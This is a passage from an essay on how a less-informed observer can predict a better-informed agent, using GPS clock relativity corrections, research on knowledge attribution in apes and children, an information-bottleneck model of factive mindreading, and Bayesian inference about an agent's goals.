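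Some philosophers would not say that Bob believes the sentence. *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs* (Moya and Grimaltos, 2013) argues that a person can consider a proposition true without properly believing it. Bob's forecasts depend on what he can infer, so it matters little whether we call his attitude belief. *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice* reports a more relevant debate, in which Maurice Bloch argued that people can hold opaque beliefs intuitively and Sperber disagreed. If Bloch is right, Bob may not notice when he is reasoning from something he only half understands.

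### Setting a satellite's clock

The Global Positioning System (GPS) shows how much of a prediction Bob can get from fragments of relativity. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and GPS World's *Inside the box* explains that a timing error of 10 nanoseconds causes a distance error of about 3 metres.

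Suppose Alice is preparing a satellite for launch and wants its clock to match a 10.23 MHz clock on the ground. Bob knows this and has to predict the frequency she will set. He uses Newtonian physics, in which a good clock keeps the same time everywhere, so he predicts 10.23 MHz. She sets it to 10.22999999543 MHz, which is 0.0046 Hz lower, or about one cycle fewer every 219 seconds.

Ashby (2003), in *Relativity in the Global Positioning System*, explains the physics behind this adjustment. Compared with a clock at rest far from the Earth, a clock on the ground runs slow by 6.97 parts in 10^10. A clock in a circular orbit of radius a runs slow by 3GM/(2ac²), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and c is the speed of light. The orbiting clock therefore runs fast compared with the one on the ground by

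6.97 × 10^(−10) − 3GM/(2ac²).

For a GPS satellite, about 26,600 km from the Earth's centre, the last term is 2.50 × 10^(−10), so the clock runs fast by about 4.46 parts in 10^10. Over a day, it would gain about 38 microseconds, and light travels about 11 km in that time.

Bob's Newtonian physics is still good enough for predicting the satellite's orbit. The review's section *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* uses Newtonian mechanics to calculate the satellite's motion when deriving the clock correction. So the commenter was right that Bob should not abandon Newton on learning that Alice has a better theory, since Alice also uses Newton where the difference between the two theories' predictions is small enough.

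Bob's forecast of the clock setting depends heavily on which fragment he has.

| What Bob has learned | The setting he expects |
|---|---|
| Nothing about relativity | 10.23 MHz |
| Time and space are relative | Perhaps not exactly 10.23 MHz, but he cannot say which way |
| Moving clocks run slow | Above 10.23 MHz |
| Clocks up there run fast | Below 10.23 MHz |
| Clocks up there gain 38 microseconds a day | About 10.2299999955 MHz |
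| The whole calculation | 10.22999999543 MHz |

"Clocks up there run fast" gives Bob the direction of Alice's adjustment but not its size. If he also knows that the clocks gain 38 microseconds a day, he can calculate the size without understanding relativity. He divides 38 microseconds by the 86,400 seconds in a day and multiplies by 10.23 MHz, which gives an adjustment of 0.0045 Hz, within 2 per cent of the true value.

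"Moving clocks run slow" is also true, but it leads Bob to predict an adjustment in the wrong direction. GPS World reports that the satellite's motion makes its clock lose about 7 microseconds a day, while the weaker gravity makes it gain about 45. If Bob knew only about the 7 microseconds, he would expect Alice to set the clock about 0.0008 Hz above 10.23 MHz, which is further from the truth than if he had never heard of relativity. To avoid the mistake, he needs to know that there is a larger, opposite effect.

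A number taken on authority can also be wrong. In the mailing-list discussion *GPS clock offset frequency*, Mayer (2010) asked which of two published settings was correct, 10.22999999543 MHz or 10.229999999543 MHz. Magnus replied by citing the official specification, which agrees with the shorter number. The extra 9 makes the adjustment ten times too small. Bob could have found the error by checking the setting against the 38 microseconds, since he can use one fragment to test another without fully understanding either.

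Bob may also predict the adjustment for the wrong reason, such as thinking that an 11 km error would make GPS useless for finding a position. According to GPS World, if all the satellites had identical circular orbits, their clocks would all gain the same amount. The receiver would treat the shared error as an error in its own clock, and the calculated position would not change. The people who would notice are those who use GPS to tell the time, because they expect it to be accurate to about 100 nanoseconds. If Alice cared only about positions, this part of the error would give her much less reason to adjust the clocks, so Bob should be less confident that she would.

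### Putting a limit on Newton's error

The other commenter advised treating Newtonian physics as an approximation and finding out how wrong it could be. This can work well, but Bob has to test the approximation under conditions like those he wants to predict. Suppose he compares a clock at the North Pole with one at the equator, both at sea level. The Earth's rotation carries the equatorial clock along faster, which makes it tick more slowly, but it is also further from the Earth's centre, which makes it tick more quickly. According to GPS World, these two effects cancel exactly, so Bob would find no difference. If he concluded that Newton's error was negligible everywhere, he would still predict 10.23 MHz for the satellite.

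A test in orbit is much more informative. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* describes the 1977 launch of NTS-2, which carried the first caesium atomic clock into orbit. People involved knew that the clock would need a relativistic correction but were uncertain about its size and even its direction, and some doubted that the effects were real. The satellite therefore carried a device that could correct the clock's frequency after launch. They left the correction off for about 20 days and found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in 10^12, compared with the 446.5 predicted by general relativity.

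According to the blog post *GPS and relativity*, a technical report on the satellite does not say whether doubts about relativity were the reason for the clock's initial setting. Whatever the reason, if Bob had access to this measurement, he could have predicted Alice's adjustment to within 1 per cent without knowing any relativity. The error would be about 0.35 microseconds a day, or roughly 100 metres of range.

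But this method gives Bob a number for one orbit and doesn't explain how that number changes in other orbits. He could use it for a second satellite at the same height, but for one at a different height he would need another measurement or more of Alice's theory.

### Deciding where a fragment applies

The two-part strategy requires Bob to decide which choices fall within the domain of Alice's known beliefs. The commenter described that domain both as whatever is closely related to those beliefs and as whatever they directly imply, which are not the same. For example, the size of Alice's clock adjustment is closely related to her belief that clocks up there run fast, but the belief doesn't imply it. Bob has to take the direction of the adjustment from this fragment and look elsewhere for the size, so he may need both parts of the strategy for a single choice.

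The subject of a belief is also a poor guide to where it matters. Newtonian physics is good enough for the satellite's orbit but not for its clock, because the clock is so precise. Bob can't tell this from "time and space are relative", since it seems to apply to orbits, which are paths through space, as much as to clocks. Ashby (2002), in *Relativity and the Global Positioning System*, puts the relativistic effects at about 10,000 times too large to ignore. If the satellite carried a wristwatch that gained a second a day, Alice wouldn't need to worry about another 38 microseconds. Bob needs to know roughly how large the effect is to tell when the fragment matters, and he may not know that.

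Even a fragment that is correct for GPS satellites can fail for others. In a low orbit, such as the Space Shuttle's, the satellite's speed affects the clock more than the weaker gravity does, so the clock runs slow. The two effects cancel at an orbital radius of about 9,545 km. At a height of 300 km, the formula gives a loss of about 26 microseconds a day. Alice would have to set that clock above 10.23 MHz, but if Bob believed that clocks in orbit run fast, he would predict that she would set it below.

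A fragment of Alice's theory can be true without telling Bob how she will act on it. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* reports that it has become common practice not to apply the factory adjustment to rubidium clocks, because their frequency can jump unpredictably during launch. Operators instead measure these clocks in orbit and send users the correction. The fragment is true of rubidium clocks, but it doesn't tell Bob that Alice will wait until after the launch to correct them.

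If Bob isn't sure whether a fragment applies, he can average the forecasts made with and without it. Suppose his Newtonian model gives probabilities of 0.01 to a lower setting, 0.98 to no adjustment and 0.01 to a higher setting. Applying the fragment changes these to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives 0.48, 0.51 and 0.01. The base-2 logarithmic scores are as follows.

| Clock | Alice's factory adjustment | Newton only | Fragment applied | Average of the two |
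|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium clock, GPS orbit | Lower | −6.64 | −0.07 | −1.06 |
| Rubidium clock, GPS orbit | None | −0.03 | −4.64 | −0.97 |
| Caesium clock, low orbit | Higher | −6.64 | −6.64 | −6.64 |

Averaging limits Bob's losses on the first two clocks but doesn't help with the low orbit, because neither forecast gives a higher setting any real chance. Newton gets the rubidium clock right, but only by accident, since Bob thinks the clock needs no correction.

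### When the fragment contradicts Bob's own model

In Bob's Newtonian model, time passes at the same rate everywhere. If he is certain of this, he gives zero credence to the claim that a perfectly good clock runs fast in orbit, and conditionalization can never raise that credence. He therefore needs to have some doubt about Newtonian physics before he can learn anything from Alice. He can do this by treating it as an approximation, with a high credence that it is accurate enough for most purposes and a low credence that it is exactly right.

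Contradictions are harder to notice when Bob fills the gaps in a fragment with his own beliefs. Suppose he hears that the clocks will run fast but still assumes that good clocks always agree. He will infer that these clocks are faulty and predict that Alice will repair or replace them. He has reasoned correctly from a true belief of Alice's, but he added an assumption that she rejects. The two-part strategy can lead to this mistake, because Bob uses his own model for whatever her known beliefs do not directly imply.

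Bob might catch the error by comparing several satellites. Faulty clocks would probably gain or lose different amounts, whereas GPS World notes that clocks in identical circular orbits would all gain at the same steady rate. If he knew they all ran fast by the same amount, he would have reason to doubt that they were faulty, even if he had no other explanation.

Sometimes Bob's own knowledge supplies what Alice's theory leaves out. Satellite orbits are slightly elliptical, so a satellite's speed and the strength of gravity change as it orbits, and its clock alternately gains and loses a few tens of nanoseconds. Relativity gives the size of this error but doesn't determine whether the satellite or the receiver should correct it. In GPS, the receivers make the correction, because the early satellites had little computing power. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* says that satellites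 in GLONASS, another navigation system, appear to make it themselves before broadcasting the time. If Bob knew nothing about relativity but a lot about the onboard computers, he could have predicted where each system makes the correction better than a physicist unfamiliar with those computers.

Even if Bob had known the whole theory and done the relativistic calculation perfectly, he would have predicted a slightly different frequency from the original factory setting. The first GPS specifications were slightly wrong because someone had left out an effect of the Earth's rotation at one stage of the calculation. Managers learned of the mistake in the early 1980s but took eight years to change the specifications.

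## Tracking what the agent knows without modelling its beliefs

Bob may know none of Alice's beliefs about a question and still know that she has the answer. For example, a patient who has never heard the word "dissection" can be sure that his surgeon knows what is wrong with him. Factive tracking means recording which facts an agent knows without separately modelling what it believes. The patient does this if he records only that his surgeon knows what is wrong. This takes far less effort than reconstructing her theory, but how much it helps him predict her depends largely on what he knows himself.

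### Knowing that someone has the answer

Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Knowledge before Belief* that you can say "Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper" without knowing where to buy one yourself. To think this about Suzy, Bob needs only a question and the assumption that it has a true answer. He can record that she knows the answer without knowing it himself, because the facts determine what it is. If the only seller is a kiosk at the station, then Suzy knows that the kiosk sells Italian newspapers, even if Bob has never heard of the kiosk.

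Bob can't attribute a belief in this way, because beliefs can be false. The place that actually sells the newspaper may not be where Suzy *believes* she can buy it. She might be thinking of the kiosk, or of a bookshop that stopped stocking the paper last year. To record where she believes she can buy it, Bob would have to name the place himself, which he can't do. He could record that she has some belief about where to buy it, but that would give him no reason to expect a newspaper if he followed her. English grammar reflects the difference, since people can "know where" to buy a newspaper but cannot "believe where" to buy one.

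Egocentric ignorance is representing someone else as knowing something you don't. Phillips and colleagues treat the ability to do this as one of four marks of knowledge attribution. Another is that people can know only what is true. Knowledge also requires more than a belief that happens to be true. Suppose John thinks he has a house key in his pocket. That key has fallen out, but there is a second one in his other pocket that he has forgotten about. He is right that he has a key, but he doesn't know it. Finally, knowledge does not depend on a particular sense, so John could know where a key is by seeing it, feeling it or working it out.

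Factive tracking covers only truths, so Bob cannot use it to represent a mistake. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* explains that attributing to Mara the knowledge that it is raining presupposes that it is raining. This limitation matters little if Bob thinks Alice is never wrong, since he then has no mistakes to represent.

Factive tracking would save him no effort, however, if he had to work out what Alice believes before he could decide what she knows. Many philosophers have analysed knowledge as belief plus further conditions, which suggests that people might judge what someone believes before judging what they know. In 2018 Phillips and several colleagues tested this by asking participants to judge, as quickly as they could, whether a character "knows" something or "thinks" it. Participants answered faster about knowing,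 whether the right answer was yes or no. The same was true in French, where the word for "think" is more common than the word for "know", so word frequency probably doesn't explain the difference. If people judged knowledge by first judging belief, the judgments about knowledge should have taken longer.

Research on distraction supports the same conclusion. Dungan and Saxe (2012) had people do a second task while watching videos of someone who either knew where an object was or had a false belief about it. The viewers made systematic errors in predicting where the person would look when that person had a false belief, but not when the person knew where the object was.

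### Apes and infants who know less than someone else

In most experiments on understanding other minds, the participant knows more than the agent they are reasoning about. In the standard false-belief test, for example, a child sees a toy being moved while another character is out of the room. Bob knows less than the agent he is predicting, and only a few experiments test that situation.

In *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes* (Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009), chimpanzees, bonobos and children with an average age of five competed with a person for a hidden reward. In one condition, an ape saw its competitor watch the experimenter hide food in one of two containers, but could not see which one. The experimenter then swapped the containers' positions in full view of both, and the competitor reached for one of them. Phillips and colleagues report that the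 apes markedly preferred the container their competitor reached for, and take this as evidence that the apes represented the competitor as knowing where the food was.

The apes might simply have chosen whatever someone else was reaching for. A control condition counts against this, because apes that had seen that the food was in the other container ignored the reach. But apes might still follow any reach when they have no better information. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare how apes respond when the person reaching had watched the food being hidden and when that person had not.

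In the false-belief condition, the experimenter swapped the containers after the competitor had left the room or turned around. The competitor then reached unsuccessfully for the wrong container, so the best choice was the other one. The children worked this out, but the apes did not. Factive tracking would explain the apes' failure. An ape using it could record that the competitor no longer knew where the food was, but not that he believed it was in a particular wrong place. His reach should then have given the ape no information about where the food was, so the ape should have chosen each container about equally often. An ape that always chose the container he reached for would have kept choosing the wrong one. Either kind of ape would fail the test, so the failure alone is not strong evidence for factive tracking.

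Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, found the same division between knowledge and belief in chimpanzees competing for food. The chimpanzees were more willing to go for the better food when their rival had not seen where it ended up. But they did not distinguish a rival with a false belief from one who was uninformed. Six-year-old children made both distinctions.

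The evidence about infants comes mainly from pointing. In a study by Behne and colleagues (2012), an experimenter hid an object in one of two boxes so that infants could not tell which, then pointed to a box, and the infants searched there. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the infants understood that the experimenter knew something they did not. But an infant could also pass by having learned that people usually point at interesting things, without thinking about what anyone knows.

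Two other experiments make that explanation less likely. Begus and Southgate (2012) found that 16-month-olds' pointing to ask about something depended on how competent the adult had previously been. Kovács and colleagues (2014) found that 12-month-olds pointed more when an adult was likely to tell them something new than when the adult was likely to share what they already knew. These infants seem to have chosen whom to ask and when, which requires some record of who knows more.

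Some researchers think that apes can also represent false beliefs. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false. Researchers still disagree about how to explain such results. An ape that can represent beliefs may also track knowledge, so the disagreement does little to weaken the evidence that apes track what others know.

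### Objections from other researchers

*Actual Knowledge* replies to the commentaries published with *Knowledge before Belief*, a paper by the same researchers. One commentator, Tomasello, suggested that apes represent only which physical objects another animal is acquainted with. Kampis and Csibra pointed out that if an ape does this by tagging objects in its own picture of the world, it has no fruit to tag when it doesn't know whether there is fruit in a box. Yet apes seem to represent others as knowing whether a box contains fruit when they don't know themselves. *Actual Knowledge* therefore argues that tagging objects is too simple to account for knowledge attribution. People can also represent someone as knowing how to play the zither, and there is no object to tag for that kind of knowledge.

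Tagging can still work if Bob tags the question instead of the answer. His model of the world might have a blank entry for the prize's location, and he can mark that entry as one Alice has filled in. But he must have the entry. *Actual Knowledge* gives the example of people who don't think souls have a weight, and so cannot represent anyone as knowing how much a soul weighs.

Other commentators, including Binmore and Gordon, objected that people attribute mental states to predict and explain behaviour. The reply, *Actual Knowledge*, accepts that knowledge attribution is poorly designed for this. If someone has hidden cookies from you, knowing that they know where the cookies are doesn't help you much to predict where they will go to get them. The reply argues that the main purpose of attributing knowledge is to learn from other people. It also accepts that Bob would need some way to tell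 who knows the answer to a particular question before he could do this.

Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, later raised a different objection. They agree that some form of factive tracking comes before belief attribution, both in childhood and in evolution, but doubt that it amounts to attributing knowledge. Suppose Eve has seen Clark Kent enter a house. Whether she knows that Superman is inside depends on whether she knows that Clark Kent is Superman. Children start to understand this at about four, when they also start to pass false-belief tests. Rakoczy and Proft conclude that younger children track who has witnessed what, but not how each person understands what they witnessed.

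They also predict that adults will lose their speed advantage in judging knowledge when the answer depends on how the person describes things. People in a hurry should have trouble telling "Eve knows that Clark Kent is in the house" from "Eve knows that Superman is in the house". Those predictions would be a good test, because *Knowledge before Belief* treats knowledge attribution as a single ability.

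The objection matters for Bob's forecasts whichever side is right about children. If he knows that Clark Kent is Superman and Eve does not, a simple tag will wrongly lead him to expect her to go to the house when she needs Superman. If Alice knows this and Bob does not, he will correctly record that she knows Clark Kent is in the house, but he won't foresee that she will go there to find Superman.

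### The box task

Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, asked when factive tracking is the best strategy for an observer with limited capacity. They gave simulated observers a prediction task and calculated the best way for each one to use its capacity, without programming factive tracking into the model.

The task involves an actor and several closed boxes, one of which contains a valuable item. Four variables describe what happens before the actor chooses:

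- B is the box in which the item starts, with every box equally likely.
- A is 1 if the actor sees the item go into box B, and 0 otherwise.
- D is 1 if the item then moves to a new random box without the actor noticing, and 0 if it stays where it is. The new box can be the same as the old one.
- S is the box that contains the item at the end.

The actor then chooses a box, Y, and wins the item if Y matches S. An actor that did not see the item chooses at random. With three boxes, an actor that saw it go into box B chooses B about 91 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two by mistake. The actor never suspects that the item may have moved, so its choice depends only on A and B. S helps predict the choice only because the item is usually still in box B.

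The observer has to predict Y. It already knows S, the location of something valuable, because that is worth knowing for other reasons, so Quillien and Taylor-Davies let it use S without compressing it. It can also find out about A, D and B, but it must compress what it learns into a representation, Z, which we can think of as a short note.

The cost of the note is the mutual information between it and the three variables. Writing X for A, D and B together, this is

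I(X; Z) = Σ P(x, z) × log [P(x, z) / (P(x) × P(z))].

It is zero if the note has nothing to do with X, and it grows as the note preserves more detail. The observer's capacity, C, is the largest value it can afford. The best note is the one that achieves

maximum I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C.

The quantity I(Y; Z | S) measures how much information the note gives the observer about the actor's choice beyond what S already gives. It equals the improvement in the observer's expected logarithmic score from having the note, if the observer makes the best possible use of it. This way of choosing what to keep and discard is the information bottleneck method. Quillien and Taylor-Davies do not suggest that animals do this calculation, but evolution, development or learning might have produced strategies close to its solution.

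Their main example has three boxes, a 0.2 probability that the actor sees the item and a 0.05 probability that it moves. Recording A in full would take 0.72 bits, D 0.29 and B 1.58, or about 2.6 in all. B takes the most bits because it has three equally likely values. It is also usually redundant, because the observer knows S, and B differs from S only about 3 per cent of the time. Recording only whether the actor knows where the item is takes 0.70 bits.

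### What the observers predict

Quillien and Taylor-Davies compared observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1 in four situations. The observer with no capacity cannot learn anything about the actor, so it makes the same prediction every time. It predicts that the actor is more likely to go to the box that contains the item, because actors go there most often.

The observer with a capacity of 0.5 bits uses factive tracking. It extracts information about A and D but none about B, and its note has only two values, which the paper labels "knowledge" and "ignorance". If the actor saw the item and the item stayed put, the note is usually "knowledge", and the observer predicts that the actor will go to S. Otherwise the note is usually "ignorance", and the observer treats all three boxes as about equally likely. Sorting every case correctly takes 0.70 bits, so the observer sometimes writes the wrong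 note.

The observer with a capacity of 1 can do everything the task requires. Perfect prediction takes only about 0.8 bits, because the observer doesn't need to record where the item started if the actor did not see it.

We can use the actor's choice rule to calculate what an observer would predict with no note, with an error-free factive note, and with all the relevant information. The table gives the probability that the observer would assign in each case to the actor choosing the box that contains the item.

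| The actor's situation | How often it arises | No note | Error-free factive note | All relevant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where the item is | 19% | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Did not see the item | 80% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Has a false belief | 0.67% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Has a belief that is true by luck | 0.33% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The experiments follow this pattern, though the forecasts of the observer with capacity 0.5 are noisier than the factive ones. In Experiment 1, the actor knew where the item was. All three observers favoured the right box, and those with more capacity were more confident. In Experiment 3, the actor had seen nothing, and the observers with capacities of 0.5 and 1 correctly predicted that the actor might go anywhere.

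The observers differed more in Experiment 2, where the actor had a false belief because the item had moved to a different box. Only the observer with a capacity of 1 predicted that the actor would go to the original box. The observer with a capacity of 0.5 gave all three boxes almost equal probabilities, slightly favouring the item's actual location.

In Experiment 4, the actor's belief was true by luck. The item left its box and returned to it without the actor noticing, so the actor would probably go to the right box. The observer with a capacity of 1 predicted this, but the one with a capacity of 0.5 predicted that the actor might go anywhere. The 0.5 observer did worse than the observer with no capacity, whose constant bias towards the item's location happened to be right. Even an error-free factive note would do worse than no note in this situation, with an expected base-2 logarithmic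 score of −1.58 compared with −1.24.

The factive strategy is still better overall because lucky beliefs arise in only one case in 300. Over all cases, the expected score is −1.548 without a note, −1.384 with an error-free factive note and −1.374 with all the relevant information. Knowing whether the actor knows therefore provides 94 per cent of the possible improvement, and knowing what it believes provides the other 6 per cent.

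### How well the model matches animals and children

Experiment 4 resembles a surprising result in research on other primates. Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019) showed monkeys an experimenter who saw a piece of fruit move into one of two containers. A screen then blocked the experimenter's view. In some trials the fruit briefly left the container and went back in, and in others the container briefly moved off the fruit and covered it again. The fruit always ended up where the experimenter had last seen it. *Actual Knowledge* reports that the monkeys expected the experimenter to reach for it there only if the container, rather than the fruit, had moved.

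If the monkeys had been modelling the experimenter's beliefs, neither movement should have mattered, since the experimenter saw neither. But they would respond this way if they stopped treating the experimenter as knowing where the fruit was once it moved without the experimenter seeing, and could not go back to doing so when the fruit returned. Phillips and colleagues describe similar failures in children aged four to six. In one story, Maxi's sister takes his chocolate out of a red cupboard while he is away, eats some and puts it back. Children of this age can usually tell what someone knows, but they wrongly predicted where Maxi would look.

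The model also fits false-belief experiments in which monkeys looked equally long whichever of two boxes a person reached into. It fits young children less well, because they tend to predict that a person with a false belief will go to the object's real location, whereas the factive observers are only slightly biased toward this prediction. Quillien and Taylor-Davies acknowledge this mismatch.

These comparisons are about the pattern of successes and failures, and nobody has measured an ape's capacity in bits or how often the apes around it have false beliefs. The model therefore shows that factive tracking *can* be the best use of limited capacity, but not that this is why apes use it. Quillien and Taylor-Davies predict that species able to process more information should show more signs of representing beliefs, even when the species are closely related. Failing to find this could count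 against their account.

### When the content of a belief is worth recording

When false beliefs are rare, even the observers with the most capacity in the model mostly record just that the actor knows where the item is. They add what the actor believes only if the item has moved, because assuming that it knows the location would then give the wrong prediction.

This hybrid strategy predicts as well as recording every belief and needs fewer bits. In the main example, a note that always gave the actor's belief would need 1.04 bits, while one that gave it only after the item had moved would need 0.80. This advantage disappears if the item moves often. With a 0.5 probability of a move, the hybrid note would need 1.08 bits, slightly more than always recording the belief. Quillien and Taylor-Davies find that the note needing the fewest bits usually mixes the two methods, and relies more on recording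 beliefs as moves become more common.

Factive tracking is also less useful to limited observers when false beliefs are common. It appears most clearly when the item rarely moves and the actor has a low or moderate chance of seeing it. It becomes more common as the number of boxes rises, because a belief's content then takes more bits to record. With five boxes, an observer given more capacity can jump from using two different notes to using seven, adding one for each place where the actor might think the item is.

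The model counts only the effort of making the note, not the effort of working out a prediction from it. In a preliminary analysis, Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that strategies that represent beliefs also take more effort at the prediction step, so including that step would probably not change the main result.

### When the observer does not know the location for free

Quillien and Taylor-Davies ran control simulations to find out how much depended on knowing S. When the observer had to use capacity on S as well as on A, D and B, the advantage of factive tracking disappeared. Observers with little capacity behaved like less confident versions of the ideal observer, and the low-capacity observer did exactly as well with false and lucky beliefs as with knowledge.

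This happens because the actor goes where it saw the item, even if the item has since moved. If learning either fact takes resources, the observer should learn B, which takes no more resources than S and predicts the actor's choice better. A note that the actor knows the item's location helps only an observer that can get the location from another source.

The main simulations do not describe Bob's position, because their observer always knows where the item is, so the actor never knows more about it than the observer does. The control simulations don't quite describe his position either. Their observer can still find out what the actor saw if it has enough capacity, but Bob cannot find out what his surgeon knows simply by paying more attention.

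### What carries over to a better-informed agent

Suppose Alice faces the three boxes and Bob never saw where the item went. He knows only that she watched someone hide it and that it has not moved. He should give each box a 1/3 probability of being her choice, as he would if she had seen nothing. Knowing that she knows where the item is does not improve his forecast of her choice, and in that respect the concession in *Actual Knowledge* is right.

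But Bob can now predict the result much better. If Alice knows where the item is, she will get it 91 per cent of the time, and 33 per cent if she is guessing. Once she has chosen, he can also use her choice to infer where the item is. Quillien and Taylor-Davies tested this kind of inference in three further experiments, where observers knew whether the actor had seen the item and whether it had moved, but not where it was. The observers used the same notes as before, which the simulation had optimized for predicting behaviour.

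The observer with a capacity of 0.5 did almost as well as an ideal one. It inferred that the item was probably in the chosen box when the actor knew the location, and treated the choice as uninformative when the actor was ignorant or had outdated information. The observer with no capacity always favoured the chosen box. So factive tracking works in cases of egocentric ignorance, but there it mainly helps Bob learn from Alice's moves after she makes them.

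Factive tracking can also improve Bob's forecast beforehand if people who know the answer act differently from people who don't. In the door example, Alice takes the safe payment if she knows only what Bob knows, but never if she knows where the prize is. The own-model strategy needed some estimate of how much she knew, and factive tracking can supply it with little effort. Similarly, if Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper, Bob can predict that she won't stop to ask for directions, though not which way she will walk.

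A record of "knows" or "doesn't know" is too crude when Alice has part of the answer, such as the tip that is right 70 per cent of the time. With that tip, she sometimes opens door 1 and sometimes takes the safe payment, so Bob would rule out something she might do whichever he recorded. Quillien and Taylor-Davies describe a related problem with an actor that has ruled out one of three boxes but can't choose between the other two. An observer that treats it as simply ignorant will still expect it to look in the box it has ruled out.

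Even with a correct record of what Alice knows, Bob can't work out what she will do when her choice depends on an opaque theory. He can record that she knows how fast clocks run in orbit and expect her to set them correctly, but he can't deduce the setting from the fact that she knows the rate.

A predictor who has never thought of a question can't record that the agent knows the answer. The eleventh-century householder had never thought about how a gas behaves under pressure, so he could not record that the air conditioner's maker knew this. He could record only that the maker knew the answer to a broader question he did understand, such as how to cool a house.

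The hybrid strategy carries over more easily. Bob can use his own beliefs by default, mark the questions on which Alice knows more, and describe her beliefs separately only where he thinks she is mistaken, such as when only he has seen that the shop has closed early. He then has very little to store if Alice is rarely wrong, whereas in the two-part strategy he lists all the beliefs of hers that he knows about, including those he shares.

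But Bob may not notice that Alice is wrong. In an example from Quillien and Taylor-Davies, someone has watched a red item and a blue item go into different boxes and believes, perhaps mistakenly, that red items are the valuable ones. Suppose that person is Alice, and Bob did not see which item went where. Bob's factive record is correct, because Alice does know where both items are. If he trusts it, he will choose the box she goes to, but if she is wrong about the colours, the valuable item is in the other one.

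## Learning from what the agent has already done

Bob can also learn about Alice by watching what she does. In Demski's cheese example, Bob sees her turn left and infers that the cheese is probably on the left. He can then use this to predict her next move. If the left-hand passage forks and one branch leads back to the right, he should expect her to avoid that branch.

This works well if Bob is right about what Alice wants. If he has any doubt about that, the same turn is evidence about her goal as well as about the cheese.

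### Knowing more or wanting something else

Suppose Bob is 95 per cent sure that the cheese is on the right and 90 per cent sure that Alice wants it. Alice knows where it is. If she wants it, she goes to it, and if she doesn't, she turns left or right at random. She turns left.

She may have turned left because she wants the cheese and it is on the left, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Or she may not want it and have turned left by chance, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Bob's credence that she wants the cheese is now

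0.045 / (0.045 + 0.05) = 0.47.

If she does want it, it must be on the left. If she doesn't, her turn is no evidence about where it is, and the probability that it is on the left is still 0.05. His credence that it is on the left is therefore

(0.045 + 0.05 × 0.05) / 0.095 = 0.5.

One turn has raised Bob's credence that the cheese is on the left from 5 to 50 per cent, and lowered his credence that Alice wants it from 90 to 47 per cent. He now has two about equally likely explanations for the turn: Alice knows better than he does where the cheese is, or she has a different goal.

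This makes him less confident about her next move. If she wants the cheese, she will stay on the left at the fork. Otherwise, she will stay left half the time. He should therefore give her staying left a probability of 74 per cent. If she does stay left, his credence that she wants the cheese recovers to 64 per cent.

A left turn in a different maze would have the opposite effect. Suppose Bob is again 95 per cent sure that the cheese is on the right. Alice would turn left only 5 per cent of the time if she wanted the cheese, but half the time if she didn't, so a second left turn lowers his credence that she wants it from 47 to about 8 per cent. If Bob's credences are well calibrated, Alice's better knowledge can explain surprises in only about one maze in twenty. If she surprises him in half of them, either she wants something else or he was far too confident about where the cheese was.

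A modeller who never doubts Alice's goal cannot learn this. After her first left turn, he is certain that the cheese is on the left. If she walks past it without eating, he can suppose that she knows it is mouldy, and if she then leaves the maze, he can suppose that she knows of better cheese elsewhere. Almost any action makes sense given some belief, so he can explain away whatever she does, but his forecasts are poor. If she turns left in half of the mazes and he keeps giving a right turn a probability of 0.95, his average base-2 logarithmic score is about −2.2, compared with −1 for someone who gives each direction a probability of 0.5.

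Bob's conclusion also depends on what else Alice might want. Suppose that if she doesn't want cheese, she wants water, and Bob knows that the water is on the left. She would then always turn left when she doesn't want cheese, instead of half the time. Bob's credence that she wants cheese falls to 31 per cent, and his credence that the cheese is on the left rises only to 34 per cent. Watching her stay on the left no longer helps, because she would do that whether she wanted cheese or water. He could look for the cheese himself instead. If he finds it on the right, she did not want cheese. If he finds it on the left, his credence that she wants it returns to 90 per cent, because she would have turned left either way.

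Alice could also have made a mistake. If she takes the wrong turn 10 per cent of the time when she wants cheese, and still turns at random when she doesn't, Bob's credence that the cheese is on the left rises only to 24 per cent, and his credence that she wants it falls only to 72 per cent.

A patient has the same difficulty when his surgeon recommends an operation he thought unnecessary. She may have seen something on the scan, or she may be recommending the operation because she earns more by operating. He can't interpret the scan, but he can ask a second surgeon who would earn nothing from the operation. If that surgeon also recommends it, the fee is a much less likely explanation for the first surgeon's advice, though the patient still doesn't understand the anatomy.

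### Structural causal models

Even if Bob knows exactly what Alice wants, her past behaviour may not be enough to predict what she will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much he can infer. The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any agent that meets its assumptions.

One of their examples is a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps predict the bear's behavior, including how it might respond to a changing climate. But another bear might respond to short days instead of cold. The two would behave alike in every ordinary winter, and an observer would discover the difference only in an unusually warm one.

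Bellot and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs with a structural causal model. The model has a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from some of the other variables and from unobserved factors. It also assigns probabilities to those factors. No variable can affect itself, even indirectly. To find what would happen if someone set a variable Z to the value z, we replace Z's rule with that value and leave every other rule unchanged. This is called an intervention and written do(z).

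Alice has a model of this kind, but Bob can't see it. Its variables include her decision, D, and Y, which measures how well things turn out by her own goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. She makes the decision with the highest expected value of Y under her model.

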